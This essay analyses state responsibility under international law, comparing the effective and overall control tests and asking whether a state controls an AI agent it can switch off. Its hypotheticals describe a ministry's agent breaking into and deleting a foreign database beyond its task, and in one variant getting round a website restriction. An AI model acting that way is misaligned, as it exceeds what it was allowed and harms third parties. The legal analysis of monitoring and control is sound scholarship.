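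Cassese thinks the ICJ never showed that the effective control test is customary law. Customary law depends on what states do and what they believe the law requires, and the ICJ cited no such practice for the test in 1986. The International Law Commission then adopted the test because of the 1986 judgment, and in 2007 the Court relied on that judgment and the Commission's text to declare the test customary. Cassese complained that the Court's holdings had "a tinge of oracularity". His objection is strong, and the Court's few paragraphs on Tadić don't answer it.

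Cassese was on weaker ground when he claimed that practice supports overall control. The main cases are these:

- In *Stephens*, a claims commission attributed to Mexico the killing of an American by a guard in an irregular auxiliary of the Mexican army, which had no uniforms or insignia.
- In *Yeager*, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal attributed to Iran the acts of revolutionary guards. They had forced Americans out of their house in February 1979, kept them in a hotel for three days and taken their money at the airport.
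- In *Loizidou*, the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible when the authorities in northern Cyprus kept a woman from her property there.
- In *Jorgić*, a German court held that Bosnian Serb forces had acted on Yugoslavia's behalf, because Belgrade financed, organised and equipped them.

None of these courts looked for instructions about the specific act. But Milanović had objected that *Yeager* was about private persons exercising government powers, a ground of attribution that does not depend on control, and that *Loizidou* was about whether Turkey had jurisdiction in northern Cyprus. Cassese replied that the claims tribunal had attributed the guards' own acts to Iran and in substance found that Iran controlled them. He also argued that the European Court could not decide which state had jurisdiction without deciding which state was responsible.

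The decisions are consistent with both readings. In *Yeager*, the claims tribunal said that the guards were acting for the new government "or at least" exercising governmental authority in the absence of officials, so it did not have to choose between the two grounds. In *Loizidou*, the judges inferred Turkey's responsibility from the large number of Turkish troops in northern Cyprus. That is control over territory, as Cassese conceded, rather than a role in planning what a group does. The German court was deciding whether the war was international, and the ICJ was willing to allow overall control for that purpose. The guard in *Stephens* belonged to an auxiliary of the state's own army. The cases are decent evidence that effective control is not the only route to attribution, but they do little to show that support plus a role in planning is enough.

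Cassese also overstated how strict the effective control test is. He took it to require that the state ordered the specific operation or forced the group to carry it out. But either instructions or effective control is enough to attribute conduct to a state, so a state can have effective control of an operation without having ordered the wrongful act.

Some of Cassese's arguments were about policy. Terrorist groups work in small cells and keep their contacts with governments secret, so he thought it would be virtually impossible to prove that a government had directed each attack. Overall control would be easier to prove, because a claimant would need to show only that the government supported the group and helped with the general planning of its attacks. Whether the test would be fair depends on how often such groups do things their sponsors did not want, which Cassese did not discuss.

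Milanović, in *State Responsibility for Acts of Non-State Actors*, later defended the ICJ against two other critics, Jörn Griebel and Milan Plücken, who had argued that the Court no longer treated Article 8 as a rule of attribution because it refused to classify people acting under a state's instructions or control as organs of that state. Milanović replies that they confused two ways of attributing an act to a state. A claimant who proves that a person is a state organ, even an unofficial one, needs to prove nothing more, but for anyone else the claimant must prove a further link between the state and the act, such as an instruction. The distinction also helps to explain why overall control fits awkwardly into the law. The test makes a state responsible for everything a group does, as if the group were an organ, without requiring the complete dependence that would make it one.

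### The same facts under both tests

Suppose a government sends money and rifles to a militia across the border, and its officers help the militia's leaders plan a campaign. During the campaign the militia captures a town, but the officers have no part in that attack. Afterwards a militia commander orders his men to shoot their prisoners.

Under overall control, the shootings are the government's act. It supported an organised group and helped to plan its campaign, and it doesn't matter that nobody in the government knew about the prisoners. Under effective control, the shootings are not the government's act, because the government did not control the operation in which they happened. It may still be responsible for arming the militia. The results change if the government does less or more:

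| What the government did | Its act under overall control? | Its act under effective control or instructions? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money and rifles | No | No |
| Also helped to plan the campaign | Yes | No |
| Also ran the attack on the town | Yes | Yes, if the shootings were part of that operation |
| Ordered the shootings | Yes | Yes |

The tests therefore give different results mainly when a government helps to plan a proxy's war but takes no part in the operation in which the crime occurs. If the killers were a crowd of villagers with no commander, the results would be the same, because the ICTY would also require an instruction or later approval.

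Srebrenica may have been a real case of this kind. If a court had accepted the intelligence reports of coordination with Belgrade and applied overall control, it might well have held Yugoslavia responsible for the genocide itself. This is uncertain because the ICTY's findings in Tadić were about 1992, and the ICJ found that the ties between Belgrade and the Bosnian Serbs had weakened somewhat by 1995.

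Two ICJ judges disagreed with the court's use of effective control. Rowe's *In Search of Lost Crime*, a 2025 article in a Georgetown law journal, reports that Judge Mahiou would have applied overall control. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh thought effective control was too high a threshold and allowed states to carry out criminal policies through surrogates.

### Which test is the law today?

Effective control is the test for state responsibility under Article 8. The ICJ applied it in 1986, 2005 and 2007. Rowe notes that the 2005 judgment did not mention Tadić. To attribute a proxy's act to a state before the ICJ, a lawyer has to prove instructions, direction or effective control, or that the proxy was completely dependent on the state.

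Courts still use the overall control test to classify wars. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, called it the "correct approach" to deciding whether a civil war had become international in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader. It used the test again in the cases of Germain Katanga and Bosco Ntaganda, and the Special Court for Sierra Leone also used it to classify a war. Rowe sees these decisions as signs that overall control is gaining acceptance, but they do not contradict the ICJ, which had left open whether the test could be used to classify wars.

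Two of Rowe's other examples go further. In 2020 the International Committee of the Red Cross endorsed overall control for classifying wars, "including for the purpose of attribution". Around the start of 2000, a UN working group on arbitrary detention had to decide whether Israel was responsible for detention at Al-Khiam, a prison in southern Lebanon run by a local militia. According to Cassese, the group cited Israeli money, training and military coordination, and concluded that the militia was acting on behalf of the Israeli army. It reached this conclusion despite an Israeli statement that the militia used its own judgement in military matters, which would have counted heavily against complete dependence. But neither body can overrule the ICJ.

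### Proposals for change

Rowe wants the ICJ to adopt overall control for armed conflicts only and keep effective control for everything else. He gives the examples of Iran's support for Hezbollah and Russia's use of the Wagner Group, a private military company. Like Cassese, he argues that specific instructions are too hard to prove when states hide their dealings with such groups. He also thinks a looser test would deter governments from sponsoring armed groups, because states generally accept the ICJ's decisions as statements of the law and adjust their behaviour.

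The ICJ rejected overall control in a case about an armed conflict, which is a problem for Rowe's proposal to limit the change to armed conflict. Rowe suggests that the Court was mainly worried about extending the test to state responsibility in general. But the Court objected that the test makes states responsible for conduct that is not their own, and this is no less true in wartime. The proposal would also require the Court to let the rules of attribution vary with the kind of wrong, which it has refused to do.

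The deterrent might also be weaker than Rowe hopes. A government that wanted to avoid responsibility under the overall control test could keep sending money and weapons but stop helping with the planning. Without foreign planners, its proxies might do less harm, or they might have the same weapons and less restraint.

In *Rethinking Attribution Standards for State Responsibility Concerning Mass Atrocities*, Perez-Leon-Acevedo (2025) also uses the Wagner Group to test the existing rules. He argues that the framework of the Articles on State Responsibility still applies, but that mass atrocities raise special problems of doctrine and proof, particularly when a foreign state controls a militarised private company.

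Rowe himself gives a reason to doubt that the ICJ will change its test soon. The court depends on states to bring it cases and comply with its judgments, and governments that use proxies are unlikely to welcome a rule that makes them responsible for what those proxies do. The ICTY was a temporary court with a limited list of crimes to try, so it risked much less by displeasing governments.

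## Can an AI agent be the party that is controlled, or is it only a tool?

The courts devised both control tests for groups of people, such as the contras and the Bosnian Serb army. Article 8 covers the conduct of a "person or group of persons", and an AI agent is neither in any ordinary sense. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary on Article 2 that an act of the state requires "some action or omission" by one or more humans. It is therefore unclear whether a control test can apply to an AI agent.

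Suppose a fisheries ministry asks its AI agent to gather data on fish stocks, and the agent breaks into a neighbouring state's computers and deletes a database. If the agent is a tool, the break-in is the state's act under Article 4 without any control test, because the ministry is a state organ and its officials used the agent. But if the law treats the agent as something like a private person working for the ministry, Article 8 may apply, and the neighbour would have to show that the ministry instructed, directed or controlled the break-in.

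Treating the agent as a person therefore makes the neighbour's case harder. This gives a government that wants to avoid responsibility a reason to describe its software as independent.

Most of the lawyers discussed below think today's systems are tools. They disagree about why, and about whether the answer would change if the systems became independent enough.

### Boutin's search for the human act

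The Commission's articles and commentary refer throughout to human beings, persons and individuals, and the corporations and groups they mention consist of humans. Bérénice Boutin therefore concludes, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023), that a state cannot be responsible for a harmful outcome that does not originate in something a human did or failed to do.

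Boutin also argues that attribution requires a causal link between the human's conduct and the breach of international law. Other lawyers have called attribution straightforward here, because whatever soldiers do on duty is the state's act, with or without AI. Boutin replies that a soldier may not have done anything relevant. For example, a soldier may have the formal job of approving a system's recommendations but no real chance to assess them, because the system works too fast and uses too much data. People in that position tend to accept the machine's recommendations, which is known as automation bias. Boutin thinks it is arguable that such a soldier's approval does not count as human conduct for attribution.

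She goes through four scenarios:

1. A soldier uses an object-recognition system as a visual aid and can also see the scene directly. The soldier has genuine control, so the soldier's own conduct is the basis for attribution.
2. An air-defence system in automatic mode identifies incoming threats and fires at them. An operator may be able to abort an attack, but has little time and little idea of what is going on. Boutin relies instead on the commanders or politicians who decided to deploy the system and set the limits within which it could fire.
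3. A system combines data from several sensors and suggests targets, and an operator decides whether to attack. If the operator can really judge the suggestions, the operator's conduct is enough. If the operator's control is superficial, Boutin relies on the people who chose to adopt the system, since they were able to look into its risks and limitations.
4. A future AI behaves as an independent agent, perhaps a sentient one, and develops beyond human control. Boutin thinks its link to any human conduct could be too weak for attribution. She suggests that the AI itself could then count as an agent of the state under Article 8, acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

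For the soldier's visual aid, the air-defence system and the target adviser, the state is responsible for the conduct of whichever human Boutin picks, because operators, commanders and ministers all belong to state organs.

The choice of human would matter more if the people involved worked for different organisations. Suppose a ministry selects an agent and sets its limits, while a private company's staff supervise it with no real ability to intervene. On Boutin's reasoning, a claimant could presumably rely on the ministry's decision to deploy the agent, without having to prove that the ministry controlled the company.

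Boutin is uneasy about applying Article 8 to an AI. Doing so implies that AI systems can be independent agents with some kind of subjectivity, which indirectly supports the claim that they could have moral agency or legal personality. She would rather preserve the role of humans, including in the law of state responsibility.

Another problem, which Boutin does not discuss, is that Article 8 would work worst for the systems she wants it to cover. She turns to it because the AI has gone beyond human control, but control is one of the things that can satisfy Article 8. If an AI is too independent for its actions to count as the conduct of the people who deployed it, it is unlikely to be under effective control. Instructions might work better, since a state can instruct someone it does not control. However, the instructions have to relate to the conduct complained of, and the fisheries ministry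 told its agent to gather data, while the complaint is that the agent deleted data.

### Does attribution need a causal link?

Paola Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (2024), thinks that Boutin has misunderstood what an act of the state is. Gaeta discusses weapons that use machine learning to find and attack targets, and that may hit people or objects their users never meant to hit. She argues that these unintended strikes are plainly acts of the state that used the weapon, because a weapon is only a means of warfare, however advanced it is. The armed forces are a state organ, so an attack they launch is the state's act whatever weapon they choose.

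Gaeta says the same of any intelligent system, not just weapons. If the conduct of the people who deploy the system is attributable to the state, it does not matter that the breach resulted from the system's autonomous action. On this view, the fisheries ministry's break-in is easy to attribute to the state.

One of her objections is that Boutin applies the causal requirement inconsistently. Boutin attributes an automatic air-defence system's shots to the people who deployed it, and the causal link is their decision to use it. But somebody also decides to use the highly independent AI, so the same link exists there. If a decision to deploy is enough, the causal requirement excludes nothing in cases where a state's officials have acted, and so serves no purpose.

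Boutin could reply that causal links vary in strength. A commander who sets a narrow firing zone has more influence over what happens than one who releases an AI that later changes its own behaviour. This is reasonable, but Boutin does not say how weak a link has to be before attribution fails, so a court would have no standard to apply.

Gaeta's other objection is that causation was never part of the test. Roberto Ago, whose reports underlie the attribution rules, wrote that attribution has "nothing to do with a link of natural causality". The Commission followed him in preferring legal criteria to factual causation. According to Gaeta, attribution depends on whether people acted to perform a function of the state, which they can do without causing the breach.

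The Commission's wording could mean merely that causation is not sufficient, but Ago's wording is hard to read that way. Gaeta has the stronger argument about the law.

Even so, something has to connect the human to the event. Switching on the fisheries agent is the state's act when an official does it, but the neighbour is complaining about the deleted database, so it has to show that the deletion was part of what the official did. This is easy with weapons, because the law of war prohibits certain attacks, and an attack includes both the human act of launching it and where the missile lands. It is less natural to describe everything an office agent does over several weeks, including through other agents it recruits, as a single act by the person who started it.

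Boutin is therefore right to look for a connection between the human and the harm, but that connection probably belongs in the description of the conduct or in the question of breach. Gaeta accepts that a particular rule may require proof that an act caused damage. The claimant would first establish whose act it was, then prove causation as part of showing that the state broke the rule.

A particular rule may also presuppose a human. Gaeta's example is the law of rescue at sea, which obliges states to require the master of a ship to help people in distress. Lawyers disagree about whether this applies to a ship with no master on board. The prohibitions on attacking civilians do not raise this problem, because they bind the warring parties directly.

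Gaeta also warns that doubting attribution would make violations even harder to establish. States already disclose little about how they conduct military operations, and they could then also argue that an unlawful attack was caused by software that nobody could predict or explain. This is a good reason for a court to prefer the tool view where the texts are ambiguous, though it does not show what the law is.

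A few scholars are more sceptical than Boutin. Magdalena Pacholska (2022) writes in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that J.-G. Castel and Matthew Castel asserted in 2016 that the conduct of fully autonomous machines is not attributable to a state that lacks direct and effective control over it. This seems to apply a condition from Article 8 to equipment used by a state organ. A navy cannot steer a mine after laying it, but the explosion is still the navy's act. The Castels' position makes sense only if the machine is already a separate party, which is the point in dispute.

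### Pacholska's proposal to treat weapons as state agents

Pacholska tests the law on an imaginary case in which an automated gun system protects a military base near a front line. Villagers fleeing an attack run towards the base, carrying machetes to defend themselves. They do not respond to warnings, and the system identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, the sentries wrongly confirm that the villagers are hostile, and the commander authorises fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without separate confirmation.

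Pacholska thinks the state may have broken no rule in the version with the sentries, provided the commander took every feasible precaution and made an honest and reasonable mistake. (Gaeta disagrees, and thinks such mistakes make no difference to many of the relevant rules.) In the fully autonomous version, nobody did everything feasible to verify the target, so there was a breach. The wrongful conduct was the commander's decision to use the weapon. Because the commander is an organ of the state, that decision is the state's act, and Pacholska sees no need to prove a causal link.

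So far this is close to Gaeta's view, but Pacholska also makes a proposal for future weapons that could change their own operating rules beyond any set framework. Suppose such a weapon passes its legal review, a commander uses it in conditions like those of its tests, and it malfunctions anyway. Pacholska thinks it would be unfair to put the commander through military justice so that the state can be held responsible. She would instead treat the weapon as a state agent and read Article 4 as covering "organs or agents". The state would then be responsible for the weapon's conduct much as it is for a soldier's, with no control test. She says this would change the law.

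For textual support, Pacholska relies on the Commission's commentary, which often mentions "organs or agents", and on the International Court of Justice, which once defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". She says that nothing in this definition prevents it from applying to objects, but that reading is optimistic because the definition says "any person".

Her argument from fairness is also weaker than it looks, because attribution does not depend on fault. A state can be responsible for a commander's act even if no one finds the commander personally guilty. Treating the weapon as an agent might make more difference to whether there was a breach. If the commander took every precaution, then on Pacholska's own view of honest mistakes the state may have broken no rule, and the proposal would allow a court to look at the weapon's conduct instead. But the court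 would then have to decide whether a weapon can make an honest and reasonable mistake, and it is hard to see how a court would decide that.

Similar ideas exist outside the law of weapons. Gaeta describes a 2013 proposal by A. Guarino to recognise autonomous software used in cyberattacks as a state agent, with signatures or watermarks in its code to show whether it is civilian or military. She rejects the proposal for the same reason she rejects Boutin's use of Article 8: if state officials deployed the software, there is no gap for the new category to fill.

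### Can software be an "entity"?

In a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), Samuli Haataja also starts from the view that autonomous software is a tool. One of his examples is Mayhem, a program that won a 2016 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The competing programs had to repair flaws in their own software and exploit flaws in their rivals' software, without human help. Mayhem's decisions about which flaws to repair often surprised its developers.

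Haataja does not think such surprises affect attribution. Humans gave the program its goal and capabilities, so autonomy changes the form of their control without ending it. If an official uses such a program, the legal question is whether the official was acting for the state. It does not matter whether the official works for the army, an intelligence service or any other agency.

Haataja then considers whether software itself could fit the attribution rules if a state gave it legal personality. Haataja notes that Articles 4 and 5 cover an "entity" as well as a person, and that Article 8 mentions only persons and groups but its commentary refers to "persons or entities". In ordinary English an entity is anything with a separate existence, and Haataja sees little difficulty in including software. A program could then be a state organ, a body with governmental authority, or a party acting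 on a state's instructions.

The word "entity" could cover an AI agent, but the Commission probably did not mean it to. Its commentary explains that "person or entity" includes "any natural or legal person", and its examples (an office holder, a department, a commission or another public body) are all people or organisations of people. A program with legal personality would come closer to fitting this explanation, but there would still have to be some human action behind what it did. In Haataja's view, the humans who write and register the program supply that action.

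### Is "some" human action enough?

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper about designing AI agents that refuse to breach treaties, concludes that the Commission's commentary arguably leaves room for treating AI agents as acting for the state. The paper reasons that the commentary requires an act of the state to involve "some" human action, not to consist entirely of it, and that people configure, prompt and deploy AI agents.

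The paper's preferred solution is to attribute an agent's conduct to the state without giving the agent legal personality. It suggests that an agent could be completely dependent on the state, because the agent cannot run without the state's computing power, or that the agent could fall under Article 8. States could also agree by treaty to accept responsibility for the agents they deploy, which would avoid the argument.

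This reading of "some" is plausible, and it helps most with long delegation chains. If an official starts one agent, which starts another, which starts a third that does the damage, no human chose the damaging step. A rule that required human action at every stage would not cover that step, but a rule that required only some human action could, because the official decided to start the first agent.

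However, the presence of human action does not show whose act it was. There is some human action behind everything software does, including that of the engineer who built the data centre. Attribution depends on whether the relevant human was acting for the state. If a ministry official deployed the agent, the official's conduct is already the state's act under Article 4, so the agent does not need to be a state agent as well. If a hobbyist deployed it, there was human action but no act of the state. The word "some" removes an objection to attribution without deciding whether the agent is a tool or something more.

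*Treaty-Following AI* also cites as support a 2022 report by a group of government experts on autonomous weapons. The experts affirmed that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts, including those that may involve such weapons. This is weak evidence because it leaves open which of a weapon's actions are the state's acts. According to Pacholska, the experts also stated in the report that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with humanitarian law, which fits the tool view better.

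### Why not make AI a legal person?

States could give AI agents legal personality in their own law. Haataja notes that various legal systems have given a degree of it to ships, temples and idols. In 2016 a European Parliament report suggested considering the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for making good any damage they caused. Supporters of legal personality mostly want to ensure that someone is liable when software makes decisions its users could not predict.

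This is a weaker reason in the law of state responsibility, where there is already a legal person to hold responsible, and one with far more money than any robot. The other arguments against legal personality are more specific to international law:

- *Treaty-Following AI* argues that if agents had their own international legal personality, this would separate them from the states that deploy them and blur those states' responsibility. It would also raise the awkward question of whether the agents should be parties to treaties about themselves.
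- Boutin objects to the implication that AI systems have moral agency. Pacholska shares this concern, and limits her proposal so that a weapon could be a state agent without becoming a subject of international law.
- Haataja argues that legal personality would not change the result, because a state is responsible for its organs whether or not they have separate legal personality under domestic law.

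Haataja's point is convincing for state organs, but governments also own companies that are not organs. The case of Iran's state-owned oil company showed that ownership alone does not make a company's acts attributable to the state. A government could try to exploit this by setting up an AI agent as a separate legal person outside any ministry, then insisting that claimants prove the state instructed or controlled it.

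Haataja would answer that software always contains its makers' instructions, so the state that programmed it could not escape responsibility. That may be right, but it depends on a court accepting that a general goal counts as an instruction to do whatever the software does in pursuit of it. Until a court does, legal personality would do very little for claimants and would give governments an extra argument for denying responsibility.

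### When a private contractor runs the agent

If the agent is a tool and its user is a private contractor, the control tests apply to the contractor rather than the agent. Haataja gives the example of a company that a state has authorised to develop and use autonomous software in a cyberattack. If carrying out the attack counts as exercising governmental authority, the attack is the state's act under Article 5, even if the software spreads to other countries and does more damage than anyone planned. But if the company adds a feature that locks people's files for ransom, for its own profit, the state is not responsible for that.

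A company without governmental authority falls under Article 8, unless the state later adopts its conduct. Haataja cites the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, which says that merely giving a company malware is not enough to attribute the company's conduct to the state.

The terms of a purchase could therefore decide whether using an agent counts as the state's own act. If the fisheries ministry buys an agent and ministry staff run it, using the agent is the ministry's act. If the ministry instead pays a company for data on fish stocks, and the company uses the same agent to collect it, the neighbour first has to link the company's conduct to the state. This gives governments a reason to buy the service instead of the software, much as the effective control test gives them a reason to avoid directing armed proxies closely.

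The table compares the positions under existing law, except where it mentions a proposal. Pacholska and the Castels wrote about weapons, so their entries for a ministry's agent extend their reasoning.

| Position | Soldier's weapon | Ministry's agent | Private contractor's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boutin | State's act, through the soldier or those who deployed it | State's act, through the officials who deployed it; perhaps Article 8 if it is highly independent | Depends on the contractor's link to the state, unless officials made the decisive choices |
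| Gaeta | State's act, even if the strike was unintended | State's act | State's act only if the contractor's conduct is |
| Pacholska | State's act, through the commander; directly, under her proposal | Probably the state's act, through the official | Not discussed |
| Haataja | State's act | State's act | State's act under Article 5, 8 or 11, depending on the contractor's link to the state |
| *Treaty-Following AI* | State's act, on a broad reading of the articles | State's act, on a broad reading of the articles | Largely left open; states could accept responsibility by treaty |
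| Castel and Castel, as Pacholska reports them | Not the state's act if fully autonomous and outside its effective control | Probably the same | Not discussed |

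## Is an agent under effective control if it can be switched off?

Suppose a court treats the fisheries ministry's agent, which deleted a neighbouring state's database, as a separate party rather than a tool. The neighbour then has to meet one of the control tests. The ministry's lawyers will say that nobody at the ministry chose the target or knew about it. The neighbour's lawyers will probably reply that the ministry could have switched the agent off.

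### The argument from the off switch

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that a state's prompts, its computers and its power to shut an agent down together amount to effective control. The argument starts from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, whose Rule 17 restates Article 8 for cyber operations. According to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, the experts who wrote the manual adopted the effective control test of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The essay adds that their rules do not represent any state's views and may not reflect settled law.

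As *Treaty-Following AI* quotes the manual, a state has effective control in any of these situations:

- It "determines the execution and course of the specific operation".
- It has "the ability to cause constituent activities of the operation to occur".
- It can "order the cessation of those activities that are underway".

The paper argues that states naturally meet this standard with their own agents. Officials write the prompts that start the agent. The state supplies the internet connection and software tools that the agent needs for every step, and it can, or should be able to, pause or stop the agent immediately.

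The paper also argues that an agent would probably count as completely dependent on the state, because the state has to supply computing power for as long as the agent runs, even if a private company trained the underlying model. It adds that a state exercises a "great degree of control" over a loyal agent simply by giving it goals.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 11*, a worked example from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, notes that instructions, direction and control all involve some form of subordination to the state. An agent that exists only to do a ministry's work is clearly subordinate, but that alone doesn't establish effective control, since a subordinate can still do things that nobody above it controls.

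The argument also depends heavily on the word "or". If each item on the list is enough alone, a state has effective control of any operation it can stop. The ICJ has never held this. It is more natural to read the two abilities as part of what it takes to determine the course of an operation. This reading also fits Stefan Talmon's formula, which Mačák adopts, because a state that can only end an operation does not control how it begins or is carried out.

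### Agents that act lawlessly

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that refuse to breach treaties, partly out of concern that other agents will act lawlessly. The paper acknowledges that this concern makes its argument awkward, since it is odd to say that a state effectively controls a lawless agent.

The paper replies that states control people and software in different ways. A government controls a militia by threatening consequences, such as withdrawing money or political support, and usually cannot stop it mid-attack. With software, a government can build in limits and kill-switches or cut off the computing power. The paper suggests that this is a different but legally valid form of effective control, and leaves the full argument for later work.

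Part of the difficulty is that a "lawless" agent can still be perfectly obedient. If an agent breaks a treaty because this is the quickest way to do what its ministry wants, there is no particular reason to doubt that the ministry controls it. Control is harder to establish when an agent departs from what its ministry wants. The paper's point about prompts is of little help in that case because it was about loyal agents. The argument for control then has to rest on the state's possession of the computers and its ability to switch the agent off.

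### Stopping and steering

The International Court of Justice treated the United States' power to cut off the contras' aid as only a potential for control, and Mačák likewise requires actual control.

An off switch gives a state much more power than control of a budget does. The contras fought on without American military aid, whereas an agent stops at once if it loses its only computers. *Treaty-Following AI* rightly treats this difference as important. But the switch only increases the potential for control, and being able to stop an agent does not mean directing what it does. If a ministry has a perfect switch and never uses it, there is still no evidence that it exercised control.

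Treating the ability to stop an agent as effective control would also have strange and harmful results. A government can usually order a data centre on its territory to shut down, so it would effectively control every private agent running there. The law would also encourage governments that wanted to avoid responsibility to deploy agents with no off switch.

The argument that an off switch gives effective control is stronger when someone supervises the agent closely, because deciding not to stop an agent can be a way of running it. An official who watches an agent work, understands each step and is ready to switch it off is deciding every few seconds that it should carry on. She seems to have no less control than an officer giving orders by radio.

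This official has knowledge and time to act, which a ministry with an off switch may lack. A switch is therefore good evidence of control over an operation only if somebody knew what the agent was doing and could have stopped it before it finished. The neighbour would also have a stronger claim if officials had paused the agent a dozen times to correct its course, because it could argue that they were using the switch to steer the agent.

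Speed makes effective control harder to prove. Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, points out that automated hacking tools can work across networks within seconds, possibly in ways their operators cannot monitor or control in real time. Recent evidence also shows that AI models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Is computing power like the contras' aid?

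In some ways an agent is far more dependent on its ministry than the contras were on the United States. The ICJ was not satisfied that the United States had created the contras, who were already fighting, with few resources, before the United States took advantage of them. A ministry that sets up an agent creates something that did not exist before and had no quarrel of its own. The Court also said it could infer dependence from how a state selects a force's leaders, trains and equips it, plans its operations and chooses its targets. A ministry does rather similar things when it picks a model, configures it, gives it tools and writes its goal.

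The contras' dependence on the United States did not make them an American organ without evidence of control. An AI agent's need for a state's computing power can show that it is dependent on that state, but *Treaty-Following AI* relies largely on the agent's prompts for evidence of control.

A prompt may be weaker evidence of control than the paper assumes. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for harm done by AI agents, looks at the American law on hiring. Someone who controls how the work is done is an employer, and is liable for wrongs the worker commits in doing it. Someone who specifies only the result has hired an independent contractor, and is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. *Acting with AI* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to arrange a speaking slot. The user does not choose whom the agent contacts, what position it takes in negotiations or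 what terms it proposes, so the relationship looks more like hiring a contractor. This is only an analogy, but it illustrates how a ministry can have complete control over an agent's goal and very little over what the agent does to reach it.

The agent's freedom to choose its methods may also prevent it from counting as completely dependent. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) describes a completely dependent body as one that carries out its functions "without any degree of operational autonomy". Read literally, this description would exclude every AI agent, because a system that cannot choose its own steps is not an agent.

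That reading is probably too literal. At Srebrenica, the independence that counted was a disagreement between the Bosnian Serb and Yugoslav leaders over strategy, or what to do. An agent that always pursues its ministry's goal has no independence of this kind, however inventive its methods. Chen and colleagues themselves describe a team from a private security company and several government bodies that a state sets up to manage a cyber emergency. They think the team could count as a state organ if the state keeps full authority over its activities. Its members would presumably still decide how to repair a server.

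Complete dependence is therefore the stronger of the two arguments in *Treaty-Following AI*, at least for an agent that a ministry sets up, hosts and supervises closely. The main objection is that the ICJ said findings of complete dependence must be exceptional, but nearly every agent that a government hosts would qualify if computing power and a prompt were enough. A court could answer that the test is strict because people are presumed to be able to act independently, and that this presumption is weaker for software.

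A neighbouring state that won by arguing that an off switch gives effective control would have made its case harder than necessary, since treating the agent as a tool gives much the same result without any control test.

### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, a fisheries ministry tells its agent to collect data on fish stocks in shared waters, and runs it on the ministry's own servers. The agent can browse the internet, write and run programs, and use the ministry's accounts, and nobody has told it to stay out of foreign systems. It records each action in a log, which an official reads after every 400 actions. If the agent acts every three seconds, she reads the log every 20 minutes.

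Between two of these reviews, the agent breaks into the neighbour's database, copies it and deletes it. This takes 90 seconds and about 30 actions. A stop order takes five minutes to work, because the official must reach an engineer, who must then cancel the agent's passwords and shut down its programs.

Even if the official had been watching live and ordered a stop the moment the break-in began, the agent would have finished three and a half minutes before the order took effect. To interrupt it, she would have had to give the order more than three and a half minutes before the break-in started.

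The ministry's goal is relevant mainly to whether it gave instructions. It told the agent to collect data, so the neighbour can argue with some force that copying the database was part of the job. Deleting the database seems to go beyond that job. Mačák imagines a similar case in which a state hires a company to look for weaknesses in the state's own networks, and the company's employees use their access to attack another country. Mačák thinks this attack is not the act of the state that hired the company, because it goes beyond what is incidental to the work. The neighbour would also have trouble proving direction, since direction must also relate to the conduct in question, and Mačák notes that "merely general control" does not satisfy it.

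The permissions made the break-in possible, but giving someone the means to act is different from controlling the act. This makes it hard to satisfy the part of the Tallinn formula about causing an operation's activities to occur. An internet connection lets an agent do thousands of things but doesn't cause it to do any particular one. Narrow permissions would be better evidence of control. A ministry that lets its agent visit only ten approved websites has decided in advance much of what the agent will do, while this ministry left nearly everything to the agent.

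Monitoring does not help the neighbour much either. The official learns about the break-in up to 20 minutes after it happens. This is closer supervision than the United States seems to have had over the contras, and it supports the argument for complete dependence, but it gives her no influence over those 90 seconds.

The switch could not have stopped the break-in, which was over before an order to stop could have taken effect. Being able to switch the agent off therefore did not amount to effective control, even on the most generous reading of the Tallinn formula.

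On these facts the ministry did not have effective control of the break-in. One could argue for complete dependence, because the ministry created the agent, hosts it and checks on it regularly, and the agent has no aims apart from the ministry's. That argument would be weaker if the ministry mostly left the agent alone between reviews instead of using its position to control what the agent did.

The neighbour's best reply on effective control is to define the operation more broadly, as the whole afternoon's data collection, with the break-in as one event during it. The ministry started that operation, set its limits, checked it every 20 minutes and could have ended it at five minutes' notice. This is fairly close to controlling its beginning, conduct and end, and a claimant does not have to prove control over each unlawful act within a controlled operation.

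This argument supports the conclusion of *Treaty-Following AI* more convincingly than the off switch does, but it is weaker when an agent's work is long and open-ended. An afternoon's work towards one goal resembles a single raid, while a year spent on whatever the ministry needed is more like a campaign. The ICJ has held that general control over a campaign is not enough to establish effective control.

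### Changing one fact at a time

In this table, the operation is the break-in alone, and everything else in the hypothetical stays the same.

| Changed fact | Effective control of the break-in? |
|---|---|
| An official watches live, and a stop order works in two seconds | Probably, if she understood what she saw and let it continue |
| A stop order works in two seconds, but nobody is watching | No. The ministry has a better switch, but nobody decided anything |
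| The agent must ask before entering a foreign system, and an official approves this one | Probably for the entry and copying, though less clearly if she approves hundreds of requests a day without reading them |
| The break-in lasts six hours, and an official reads about it in the log and lets it run | Probably from the time she read the log, but not before |
| The ministry told the agent to get the database by any means | The neighbour need not prove it, because the instruction is enough, at least for the copying |
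| The ministry limited the agent to ten websites, and the agent got round the limit | No. The ministry tried to control the agent and failed |

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a state which keeps supplying computing power to an agent may be tacitly endorsing what the agent does, so that the conduct becomes the state's own. This would be a form of adoption under Article 11. In the six-hour break-in, it probably stretches that article too far if the official merely failed to act, since even open approval is not usually enough. A deliberate decision to let the agent finish would be better evidence of adoption, and would also help to prove control.

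These changes have little effect on complete dependence, which concerns the whole relationship between the agent and the state. Ownership of the computers affects it more.

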